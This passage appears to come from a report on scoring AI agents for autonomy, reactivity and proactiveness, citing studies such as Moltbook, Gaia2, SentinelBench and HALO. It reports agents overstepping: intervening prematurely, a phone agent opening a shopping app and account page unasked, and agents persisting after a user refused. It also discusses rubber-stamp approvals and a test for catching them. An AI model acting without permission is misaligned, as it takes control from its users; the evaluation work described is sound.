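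*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people did this, because most of the commands may have been sensible. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do sometimes refuse when the decision is about what to do.

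Better evidence would include how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action would affect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also describes a direct test, in which the evaluator slips materially wrong proposals in among the real ones, blocks the resulting actions before they do harm, and records how many the reviewers catch. If they catch hardly any, a scorer should treat the system as one that runs without approval.

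### Why a time horizon doesn't measure autonomy

People often cite the time horizons published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, as evidence of autonomy. METR gives models tasks that take people a known length of time and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the start of 2026, the estimate was nearly five hours. This is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and the model might finish one in 20 minutes.

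*Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* treats task complexity and autonomy as separate quantities because a person can supervise a difficult task message by message in a chat window, or leave an agent to work on a simple one all night. People don't consider a spreadsheet autonomous, even though it recalculates in a second what would take a bookkeeper a week.

METR's tests also take place without human interaction, so the number of interventions is zero for every model on every task, and the tests cannot measure how it varies. They can show whether a system is likely to finish a job if left alone, which helps in deciding how much autonomy to grant it.

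Anthropic compares the five hours with its own 99.9th percentile, which it puts here at about 42 minutes, and suggests that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. But it warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. The conclusion may be true, but the gap between 42 minutes and five hours isn't evidence for it, because the 42 minutes are the agent's running time and the five hours are a person's working time.

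### Timing as evidence: the Moltbook study

Outsiders usually can't see an agent's logs, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer autonomy from when agents posted. Moltbook is a forum, opened in January 2026, where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, and the platform's instructions told them to check the site at a regular interval, or heartbeat, of four hours or more. They soon appeared to be founding a religion and issuing manifestos against humanity, which made news around the world. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any agent.

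Li's idea was that a timer produces regular posts and a human prompting an agent produces irregular ones. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Below 0.5, Li classes the account as autonomous. Above 1.0, it counts as human-influenced. Here are three invented accounts with five posts each, the minimum for inclusion in the study:

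| Gaps between posts (hours) | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Autonomous |
| 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 4, 28 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | Human-influenced |

The study covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of the 55,932 accounts, 82% had posted too rarely to classify. Of the 9,838 that could be classified, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. Li concludes that the famous posts were overwhelmingly the work of humans.

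However, regular timing is evidence of a timer, which a human set. Xbiff's mailbox checks would have a coefficient close to zero, so xbiff would be scored as autonomous. The third account in the table shows the opposite error. Suppose it wakes every four hours, finds nothing worth saying six times in a row, and then posts again. It counts as human-influenced because it used some discretion, even though no human intervened. An agent that posts every time it wakes has less control over its actions but is scored as more autonomous.

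Li looked for support in two other signals, the content of the posts (such as promotional language) and the profiles of the accounts' owners. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li interprets the three signals as independent dimensions of human influence, but one would also expect this result if the timing measure didn't detect human influence at all.

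A security breach created a natural experiment when it took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned on 3 February, owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents came back first.

The test has several problems:

- The baseline doesn't match the main result. If 54.8% of classified accounts were irregular, the early returners differ by 33 percentage points, not 51.
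- Elsewhere in the same paper, Li explains a high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February by saying that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before the human operators did. The two periods differ in length, so both figures could be correct, but the two explanations contradict each other.
- Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, while the timestamps in the paper put it at about 68.
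- The shutdown itself may distort the measure. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second, so an account that posted before and after would have one gap of 68 hours. An agent that posted every four hours without fail, with ten normal gaps and that one, would have a coefficient of almost 2 and count as human-influenced.

Li traced six viral themes to the first account that posted each one, and none was clearly regular in its timing. This finding is weaker than it sounds because only four of those accounts had a timing classification. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, the chance of finding none among four is about 51%.

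Li acknowledges having no sample of posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, and having written the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, so errors may remain. The evidence that people could post as any agent is a stronger reason to doubt the headlines than the timing analysis is. Anyone who runs an OpenClaw agent doesn't need to infer any of this, because the transcripts record which runs a heartbeat started.

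### Marks for the four systems

These marks follow the 1995 wording, under which a person may start the run. The stricter readings would lower most of them.

| System | Direct intervention during a run | Control over actions and state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | None needed | Fixed rule; remembers the mailbox size | In part |
| Chat model without tools | None, but a run is one reply | Chooses its words and can refuse; the developer holds the state | No |
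| Claude Code | Optional in the default mode | Makes most execution decisions; can keep notes in files | Yes |
| OpenClaw | None needed for heartbeat runs | Chooses whether to alert its owner; follows a fixed prompt | Yes |

Xbiff gets "in part" for autonomy. It can run for weeks without help, but it controls its actions only in the sense that a thermostat does. Wooldridge accepts that sense of control, but a stricter scorer could reasonably say "no".

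Autonomy is not the same as intelligence, so xbiff can score higher than a Claude model that can discuss philosophy. The chat model has no state of its own to control, since the developer supplies the conversation each time. A scorer who counts choosing words as control over action, and ignores the part about internal state, could raise the chat model's mark to "in part".

Claude Code scores "yes" for autonomy within a single turn. Over a session of about four prompts, a person steps in repeatedly, so someone scoring the session might prefer "in part". The score also drops to "in part" in manual mode, unless there is evidence that the approvals are a formality. Starting Claude Code on a schedule doesn't raise the score, because self-starting doesn't count towards autonomy under the 1995 definition.

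The heartbeat makes little difference to OpenClaw's mark, since a run that began with a message would still get "yes" with the timer off. Outside raters may give the heartbeat more credit. In Anthropic's data, a model rated the autonomy of tool calls and gave system checks during heartbeats an average of 8 out of 10, although a timer starts these checks and a person chose the timer. OpenClaw's mark rests on less evidence than Claude Code's, because it comes mainly from documentation and there are no comparable figures on how often owners step in.

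## Scoring reactivity

OpenClaw's heartbeat made little difference to its autonomy score, but it matters a lot for reactivity. To judge whether a system responds to changes "in a timely fashion", a scorer has to find out what the system can perceive, when, and how soon it needs to respond. People disagree even about what a system perceives, because they use "reactive" for three different abilities.

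### Three abilities called reactivity

The easiest reading of reactivity to meet is adapting to whatever is in the prompt. La Malfa and colleagues call language models reactive largely on this basis, since the models adapt well to a changed prompt and the prompt usually stands in for the environment. But on this reading, the person or program that wrote the prompt does the perceiving. Nearly any software that accepts input would also pass, including a search engine, which gives different results for different queries.

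A model in a loop can also read the results of its own tool calls. The coding agent that ran a project's tests learned of three failures this way and edited the code accordingly. This is perception, but the agent sees only the information it requests, and only when it requests it.

The most demanding ability is noticing a change that nobody reported. The 1995 travel assistant and xbiff both have it. An evaluator can test for it by changing something in the environment without messaging the system, then recording whether and when its behaviour changes. A system that must be told about every change is hardly keeping track of its environment, so this reading fits the 1995 wording best, and the marks below use it.

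### What the model receives, and when

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug at 9:00.

1. The model spends a minute reasoning and then requests a test run. Its input stays fixed for that minute, so any news has to wait for the next call to the model.
2. The tests take eight minutes, during which the model isn't running. A colleague edits a configuration file at 9:05. At 9:09 the model receives the test results and nothing else, unless the scaffold adds something. Claude Code's scaffold would add a note if the model had already read that file.
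3. The agent reports back at 9:15 and stops. The company's website crashes at 9:20. The model receives nothing, because nothing calls it.
4. If the scaffold has a heartbeat, it wakes the model at 9:30. The heartbeat message doesn't mention the crash, so the agent finds out only if it uses a tool to look at the website.
5. If the scaffold has an event trigger instead, a monitoring program detects the crash at 9:20 and the model receives a report straight away.

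Claude Code has had a tool for the last case since version 2.1.98. According to Anthropic (2026), it starts a background watcher, and each event the watcher detects becomes a new message in the conversation. Anthropic also offers "channels", which let a build server send failure notices to a session.

A heartbeat generally can't interrupt work. If the agent is busy, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat and tries again later. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar rule for its Hermes agent. Heartbeats run only when the session is idle, and if several come due during a long job, the agent gets only one afterwards.

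A language model doesn't perceive time passing between turns, but it can often work out that it needs to check the time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) resumed conversations after a gap and gave the models a clock tool. Four reasoning models used the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the new message omitted the date, but in only 30 of 168 when it included the date. A fifth model used the clock in 1 of 42 replies when the message omitted the date.

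Knowing the time doesn't ensure that a model uses the information well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' decisions about using tools with human judgements. Explicitly telling the models how much time had passed made no difference for most of them and improved agreement by at most 1–4% for a few.

A different scaffold can remove some of these limits. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, run several copies of a model at once with shared memory, so that one can take in new input while another is still reasoning. This worked for video, games and system monitoring without task-specific training. Such designs are still uncommon, as La Malfa and colleagues found for groups of agents.

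### Timely by what deadline?

Wooldridge's rough standard is a response in time to be of some use, so a scorer needs a deadline to test it. Suppose an agent checks for changes every 30 minutes and events happen at random times. The wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 minutes and averages 15. If the deadline is 10 minutes, the agent meets it only when the event falls in the last 10 minutes before a check, which happens one time in three.

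Thinking time makes this worse. If the agent needs two minutes to investigate and respond, the event has to fall in the last eight minutes, and the chance drops to 8/30, or 27%. In general, the chance is the deadline minus the thinking time, divided by the interval. The table shows the result for four checking intervals, before any thinking time:

| System | Interval | Average wait | Meets a 10-minute deadline |
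|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | Always |
| Hermes, in its documentation's example | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% |
| OpenClaw with some Anthropic logins | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17% |

An agent that takes two minutes to think would have to check every eight minutes to meet the 10-minute deadline every time. That means 180 runs a day instead of 48. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat that carries the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, so daily use would rise from 4.8 million tokens to 18 million. Starting a fresh session for each heartbeat cuts each run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

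The same heartbeat can score well if the deadline is looser. *HiMe* (2026), which describes an agent that monitors data from wearable health devices, counts an alert as successful if it comes within 45 minutes of the start of an abnormal reading. An agent that checks every 30 minutes would always meet that deadline if its analysis took less than 15 minutes. A scorer should therefore choose a deadline that suits the system's purpose and report it with the mark.

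Polling (checking at intervals) can also miss an event completely. If a website goes down for five minutes, a half-hourly check has a one in six chance of detecting the outage. Xbiff avoids this problem because new mail stays in the mailbox until somebody reads it.

### Tests in which the environment doesn't wait

Gaia2, a benchmark Meta introduced in 2025, simulates a smartphone with email, chat, a calendar and other apps, and the clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one of its 1,120 scenarios, the agent has to ask the colleagues its user is meeting who will order the cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The scaffold inserts notifications of important events before each call to the model. A checker compares every action that changes something against a human-written solution, allowing some tolerance on timing.

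*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but passed none of the timing tests. With minimal reasoning, it passed 5.2% of them. The best score on the timing tests was 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking.

GPT-5's score on the timing tests rose from 0% to 34.4% in an "instant" mode that ignores how long the model takes to generate text. Slowness therefore explains much of the failure, but GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tests in this mode. Some of the tests required several actions at almost the same moment, which the one-step-at-a-time scaffold couldn't fully handle.

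In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dated from September 2025, so these results can't be used to score the models people run now.

Computer games make the effect of thinking time easier to isolate. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three games that move on after the model has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. Counting tokens instead of seconds prevents hardware speed from affecting the scores, which range from 0 to 1. As the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the average score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In Snake, it crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the model was still planning from an old position. The average score of an agent that added a second, faster model, which could read the unfinished plan and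 the latest position, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Training explains part of this weakness. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small open model to play Frogger and Snake. After training in versions that waited for its moves, the model lost at least 97% of its reward when the game ran at the fastest speed tested. They then trained it in games that didn't wait, inserted new game positions into its reasoning as they arose, and gradually raised the speed. This agent lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new kind. The study shows that a model can learn to trade thinking against speed, but it covered only two arcade games and a small model, so it can't show how a large commercial agent would perform.

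*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to office work. Its 100 tasks take place in imitations of popular websites. In one, the agent watches a jobs page and applies if a role that mentions Kubernetes appears. Scripted events happen regardless of what the agent does, and the benchmark records success, reaction time and cost. GPT-5.4, the newest of the three models tested, succeeded on 68% of tasks when it had a tool for sleeping a set time between checks, with a median reaction time of 42 seconds. With a tool that waited for a described condition, it succeeded on 75%, with a median reaction time of 52 seconds.

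The gap grew when the tasks were stretched to as long as 40 minutes. The sleeping version completed 56 tasks at a median cost of $4.65 per task, while the waiting version completed 69 at $0.48. When the sleeping version failed, it was usually because it gave up before the event happened.

In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens, so an agent that watched forever without reporting anything would still have an overall success rate of 20%. GPT-4o scored 48% with the waiting tool, and 19 of those points came from tasks where the right response was to keep waiting.

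Another test, *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026), measures how an agent handles changes that arrive in the middle of a job. A main agent hands out parts of a task to subagents and keeps working until their results come in. In one example, a subagent reports that the tests pass, and another then changes the code. The main agent gets no message that the first report is now out of date. For each such event, the evaluators wrote down what the agent must change, leave alone, avoid and check again. Half the score is for how the agent handles the event and half is for the final result.

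Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, with Claude Sonnet 5 the highest. Their scores depended on reacting to the news, since three of them scored only 3.7 to 16.1 when the evaluators replayed work generated without it. Agents did worst on duplicate reports, where the right response is mostly to do nothing. They averaged 8.6 there, although this includes runs that ended before the report arrived. Reacting well includes knowing when to leave a plan alone, which also matters for keeping a goal.

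All nine agents completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they came together at the end (29.7%). Timing can't explain most of the failures, since the agents also failed about 70% of tasks when the results came together.

### Static tests and borrowed triggers

A test in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it doesn't show reactivity, though people often treat it as if it did. Some of these tests look dynamic. According to *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software behind Gaia2, VendingBench simulates a business with customers, but its clock advances only when the agent acts, and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning. A scorer can ask whether the result would differ if the agent took an hour longer to think. If it wouldn't, the test doesn't show that the agent responds in time.

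Tests with interruptions can also miss part of reactivity. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a benchmark in which users add to, revise or withdraw a request while an agent is working on a website. This tests how the agent responds to changes, but not whether it notices them on its own, because the user tells it about them.

Scorers also credit the model with work that the scaffold did. Anthropic's *Watch monitors and alerts* describes a service in which Claude watches dashboards and investigates alerts. An automated check in a tool such as Datadog sends the alert when a number crosses a threshold. In SentinelBench, the waiting tool compares versions of the page every second and calls the model only to judge whether a change is the right one. Repeating the test with the trigger off shows how much the agent notices without it.

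If the whole deployment is being scored, the trigger is part of the system and counts towards the reactivity score. The scorer should still record that ordinary code, rather than the model, detected the event, especially if someone may reuse the score for the same model in another product.

HiMe is harder to score because the model writes the trigger. A user describes in plain language what to watch for, and the model chooses the signal, the threshold and how long to wait before alerting again. Ordinary code then applies the rule. The model deserves credit for deciding what matters, but the rule can't catch a problem the model didn't anticipate.

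### Marks for the four systems

These marks require a system to notice changes that nobody reported to it.

| System | What it can notice by itself | When | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | New mail | Within 30 seconds | Yes |
| Chat model without tools | Nothing | Never | No |
| Claude Code | Whatever its tools show, and changes to files it has read | Only during a turn | In part |
| OpenClaw | Whatever it checks during a heartbeat | Within 30 minutes, if idle | In part |

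Xbiff scores highest on reactivity, although it can detect only one kind of change. The 1995 criterion doesn't require a system to judge which changes matter, so a scorer who values that ability should rate it separately.

The chat model fails the reactivity criterion because it receives only what a developer sends. Wooldridge and Jennings allow a user to be an agent's environment, so a lenient scorer could give it "in part". But on that reading, Microsoft Word would also be reactive, because it responds promptly when somebody clicks a button.

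Claude Code would score "yes" on reactivity if the session had a background watcher running, at least for the things the watcher monitors. Without one, Claude Code can't detect anything after the turn ends.

OpenClaw's score depends on its checklist as well as the timer. If the checklist file exists but contains only headings, the scaffold skips the heartbeat and the model perceives nothing. If the checklist tells the agent to look at an inbox, OpenClaw scores "yes" for deadlines well over half an hour, which would cover the conference email in the 1995 scenario. The proactiveness criterion covers whether the heartbeat also shows initiative.

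## Scoring proactiveness

A heartbeat gives a system regular chances to act, but a system can wake 48 times a day and take no initiative on any of them. Wooldridge and Jennings require "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative", and people who credit a language-model agent with this usually mean one of three things:

- **Choosing subgoals.** Somebody assigns a task, and the system works out steps that nobody listed.
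- **Unasked help.** The system notices something that affects its user's known interests, and raises it or deals with it without a request.
- **Pursuing an unassigned goal.** The system works towards an aim that comes neither from a request nor from the interests of the person it works for.

They need different tests, because a system can be very good at choosing subgoals and never offer unasked help.

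### Choosing subgoals

La Malfa and colleagues mostly mean this when they call language models proactive. Their evidence is that models can learn to split a task into parts and complete them, as AutoGPT does. They also mention models that look up missing information or ask the user to clarify an instruction.

An evaluator can test for proactiveness by giving a request that omits a step the goal requires. Suppose the request is to add a date-of-birth field to a sign-up form, but the database has no column for the date. An agent pursuing the goal will find this out, add the column or ask about it, and check that the form saves, while an agent that only follows the words will add the field and stop. The evaluator needs several such tasks with different missing steps, since a script could handle any one of them if its author knew about it beforehand.

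This test is stricter than the one for control over actions, which only required the system to act differently in different situations. Claude Code would very probably pass because it makes a large share of the execution decisions. Passing would satisfy the lenient reading of the 1995 criterion but not the strict one, because the work still begins with a request.

### Assistants that start without a request

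OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 as a first step beyond responding to requests. At the launch, Fidji Simo wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that most agents "still need to be told what to do". According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse does research each night and delivers a set of cards the next day, with suggestions such as ideas for dinner or next steps in training for a triathlon.

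A year later, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background. Meta had launched a similar product, Muse, a few weeks earlier. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. The dot places the order only after the user picks one and approves the details.

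| Product | What starts a run | What it reads | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (2025) | A nightly schedule | Memory, past chats and feedback, plus Gmail and Google Calendar if the user connects them | Both connections are off by default |
| Event-triggered tasks in ChatGPT Work (2026) | A new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a GitHub pull request | Connected apps | The user creates the task and authorises the app |
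| Dots (2026) | Background monitoring, while the user does something else | Connected apps, with read-only tools during background research | Custom rules can require approval or block an action; Enterprise administrators must switch the feature on |

An "always-on" agent only seems always on to the user, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026). The agent is inactive most of the time, and an event or a timer wakes it. Anthropic recommends storing events in a list that a separate program reads. If events call the agent directly, two that arrive at the same moment can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. After each run, the agent saves some information for the next one.

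The scaffold therefore activates the model in all of these products. Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts schedules and events, along with user requests, as outside activation. It argues that most present systems are still more reactive than proactive and lack a solution to the "activation problem" of deciding whether a situation calls for any response at all. In one example, an assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. An assistant that interrupts the user three times has failed, even though it noticed everything. The paper is purely theoretical, but it describes well what to look for after a timer has activated the model.

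It also helps to ask who chose what the system watches. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) notes that a scheduled task watches what somebody asked it to watch, whereas a dot watches its owner's apps and looks for ways to help. (Reynar's company sells a rival product, but the distinction doesn't depend on that.) In one case that OpenAI publicised, a tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

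Standing instructions make "unasked" hard to apply, because all of these users set up the assistant and wanted some help from it. A workable rule is to count help as unasked if no instruction named either the event or the response. Under this rule, the help with the forgotten invoice was unasked. If a routine fixes each bug reported in a certain channel, those fixes don't count as unasked, because whoever wrote the routine specified both the event and the response, even though nobody requested the particular fix.

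To test a system against this rule, an evaluator sets up situations where the user needs help that no instruction mentions, along with similar ones where no help is needed, and counts how often the system steps in for each kind. A system that reliably steps in when help is needed, and mostly does not otherwise, satisfies the strict reading of the 1995 criterion, as the travel assistant in Wooldridge and Jennings's scenario would.

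### A benchmark of unasked help

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the best recent test of this kind. It simulates 50 personal environments with email, calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, and has eight scenarios for each. Every scenario contains one of four types of need: a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional benefit. In one example, a calendar entry shows an upcoming trip, and the agent has to search a database for the supplies and a file for permission to buy them. What it finds may justify a reminder but not a purchase.

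The agent sees events only up to a set point. It can look things up over several rounds, then either responds once or does nothing. Ten models each produced 800 responses, and 20 human experts judged whether each was acceptable. Experts could accept doing nothing when that was the right choice. When they rejected a response, they recorded whether the agent had acted too early, too late, too much or too little.

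Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses accepted, and GPT-OSS-20B did worst, with 30.38%. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 2,188 (61.2%) were premature or went too far. Premature responses were almost three times as common as late ones.

The overall percentages hide a large difference in style. Pei and colleagues' figures allow a breakdown of each model's 800 responses:

| Model | Acceptable help | Rightly did nothing | Unacceptable intervention | Wrongly did nothing |
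|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 401 | 182 | 158 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 358 | 200 | 188 | 54 |
| Grok 4.7 | 500 | 22 | 271 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 438 | 3 | 359 | 0 |

Grok 4.7 gave more acceptable help than any other model in the table. Gemini and Claude ranked above it because they often left the user alone when that was right. Qwen was right every time it did nothing, but it did so only three times.

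ProactiveBench (2024) is now mainly of historical interest. It gave models records of a user's activity and had them propose tasks, which a second model, trained on human judgements, accepted or rejected. Its main result, 66.47%, is an F1 score, which combines the share of proposals that were right with the share of needs the model identified, so it can't be compared with HALO's 72.88%.

HALO's evaluators chose when the model ran, so the test measures judgement after waking but not whether a product wakes at a useful time. Every scenario also contains a real need at some point, which makes HALO much busier than an ordinary day and probably inflates the scores of models that tend to intervene.

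### What a false alarm costs

*PRISM* (2026), a design for a proactive agent, gives the usual reason for worrying about false alarms, which is that they "erode trust and add cognitive load", while a missed need means help doesn't arrive in time. The agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it, and sets its threshold for speaking according to how harmful a false alarm or a missed need would be.

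In a simplified version with one probability, p is the chance that the user would want the help. If a false alarm causes a loss F and a miss causes a loss M, speaking up has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and staying silent has an expected loss of pM. The agent should speak when p > F/(F + M).

Suppose forgetting an invoice causes its owner 30 minutes of trouble. If an unnecessary reminder wastes two minutes, the threshold is 2/32, so the agent should mention the invoice even if it is only 7% sure the owner has forgotten it. If the agent would send the invoice itself, and sending a wrong one leads to an hour of apologies, the threshold rises to 60/90, or 67%. This is a good argument for the read-only research and approval steps in Dots, since they replace a serious error with a minor one. Pulse makes false alarms less disruptive by saving its suggestions for one daily batch. OpenAI admits that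 some will be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user has already finished.

The same reasoning changes the ranking in HALO, which counts every unacceptable response equally. If each piece of acceptable help scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and each unacceptable intervention subtracts a fixed amount, Grok beats Gemini whenever that amount is less than about 0.88. People who don't mind dismissing notifications might reasonably prefer Grok.

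False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts when real needs are rare. Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day and there is something worth raising on two of those occasions. If it catches both and wrongly speaks up on 5% of the other 46, it produces 2.3 false alarms a day, more than half of its alerts. At 1%, false alarms fall to about a fifth of its alerts.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses data from real computer use, includes a case in which a user had several browser tabs open. When a model answered directly, it said the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it speculated that the user might be doing research, then that the user might be having difficulty, and finally offered assistance. It had no text from the tabs to check these guesses. In HALO, models that looked up more evidence tended to do better, and the top model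 used the most rounds of searching, though this is only a correlation across ten models.

Phone assistants make the same mistake with more serious results. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had no reason to act but decided its user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and went to the personal account page without asking. The benchmark also has a category for agents that continue after the user has refused an offer.

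Under the 1995 wording alone, the shopping agent deserves credit for taking the initiative, because Wooldridge and Jennings did not require initiative to be welcome. Evaluators should record false alarms alongside the proactiveness score, because otherwise an agent can raise its score by bothering people.

The field has no agreed way to weigh these errors. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys work on assistants that run all day and finds two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other. Those who studied interruptions between 1999 and 2017 measured the disruption carefully but had no capable assistant to test, while those who build proactive agents now have such assistants but address disruption only piecemeal. An adds that open-ended assistance has no validated outcome to train against, unlike mobile health, where researchers can randomize the timing of a message and measure what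 the patient does next.

### Agents left without a task

An agent that offers help without being asked is still serving a user. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines what models do without a user to serve. It ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop and gave them no task. Whenever a model finished a response, the scaffold called it again with that response as input. The model could keep notes between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't normally start conversations. It could not act on anything else. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in total.

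Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, invented a variation on an algorithm that imitates them, wrote a program to test it and then looked for bugs by reasoning through the code, which it couldn't run. In four, the model experimented on itself. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

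The patterns depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider had set the randomness of the output at or close to zero, which tends to make repeated runs alike. That can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 was set to exactly zero and was the only model to show all three patterns.

This behavior is weak evidence that models have goals of their own, because the prompt asked for much of it. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and included the sentences "All activity must originate from you" and "you must proactively choose what to explore". A model that did nothing would have disobeyed these instructions. The prompt also told the model that it existed in cycles and wrote private notes to itself, which invited it to write about what that is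 like.

The operator's replies also influenced some runs. In one, a Gemini model asked about its purpose, and the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom". In another, Claude Opus 4.1 treated its exchanges with the operator as an endless game until the operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal." The model then made finitude the main theme of its conclusions. The amount of contact with the operator varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7.

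In effect, Szeider assigned the goal of exploring, and the models chose subgoals within that very loose task by picking topics. The finding is still useful because it suggests that models have different habits when they have no further instructions, which could matter when a deployed agent has finished its work or misunderstood it. Szeider attributes the habits to training data, not to self-awareness.

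Testing for an unassigned goal would require varying the prompt. An evaluator could run the same loop with Szeider's prompt, with one that only describes the tools, and with one that explicitly permits the model to stop. If a model kept building projects in all three versions, the prompt's wording would be a poor explanation for the behavior. Szeider also reports that no model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. The models had little occasion to do either with ten cycles and two kinds of tool, so this is weak evidence about what a better-equipped agent would do.

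### Does it matter where a goal came from?

One objection to scoring a language-model agent's proactiveness is that its goals come from its user, its prompt or its training and are therefore never its own. People who make this argument sometimes cite *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996), which defines an autonomous agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and keeps acting on them "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it perceives later.

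Franklin and Graesser require an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but they explicitly allow software agents to pursue "goals designed in by some other agent". They count a thermostat as an agent but not a payroll program, because the program's output doesn't normally change what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. Neither reason concerns who set the program's goal, so failing an assistant under their definition because its user chose the goals is a misreading.

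Their definition has a different weakness. They say that every agent it covers is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. But a thermostat simply responds to its environment, and if it has its own agenda, the condition excludes hardly anything that runs continuously.

The coma test is more of a problem for language-model agents. Taken literally, it would disqualify all of them, since even the always-on ones are inactive between runs. But an always-on agent saves information for its next run, and the email it sends today can produce the reply it reads tomorrow. The payroll program has neither connection between its runs, and the lack of these connections seems to be the more important part of the objection.

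La Malfa and colleagues write that independence arises only when a model can generate its own prompt or add information to it. Taken literally, every language model does this, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. A stricter version would require the model's own text to set its next task. Szeider's loop meets that version from the second cycle onwards, although Szeider gave the instruction to explore. A prompt that a model writes for itself also comes from weights that a company trained.

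Every designed agent gets its goals from outside itself, and Franklin and Graesser say much the same of people and animals, whose agendas come from evolved drives. A criterion that demands a goal without an outside origin therefore excludes everything. It is more informative to examine whether the system derives tasks that the goal's author didn't foresee, and whether it recognises when the goal calls for no action. These questions separate a thermostat from an assistant that notices a forgotten invoice, although people supplied the goals of both. Whether the system keeps its goal when something distracts it is tested separately.

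The origin of an agent's goals does matter for responsibility, because after an accident people will want to know whether the user, the developer or the training supplied them. But Ferreira argues that even for responsibility the deciding fact is whether somebody holds a mandate over the agent, meaning an authorisation they can revoke. By that standard, an agent whose goals came from others can be fully autonomous if nobody holds such a mandate. Responsibility should be recorded separately and should not lower the score for proactiveness.

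The readings line up with the kinds of initiative as follows:

| Kind of initiative | What it satisfies | What it doesn't satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals | The lenient 1995 reading; La Malfa and colleagues' sense of "proactive" | The strict 1995 reading |
| Unasked help | Both 1995 readings | Any requirement that the agent's goals serve nobody else |
| Pursuing an unassigned goal | Both 1995 readings, with more than either requires | Any requirement that the goal have no outside origin |

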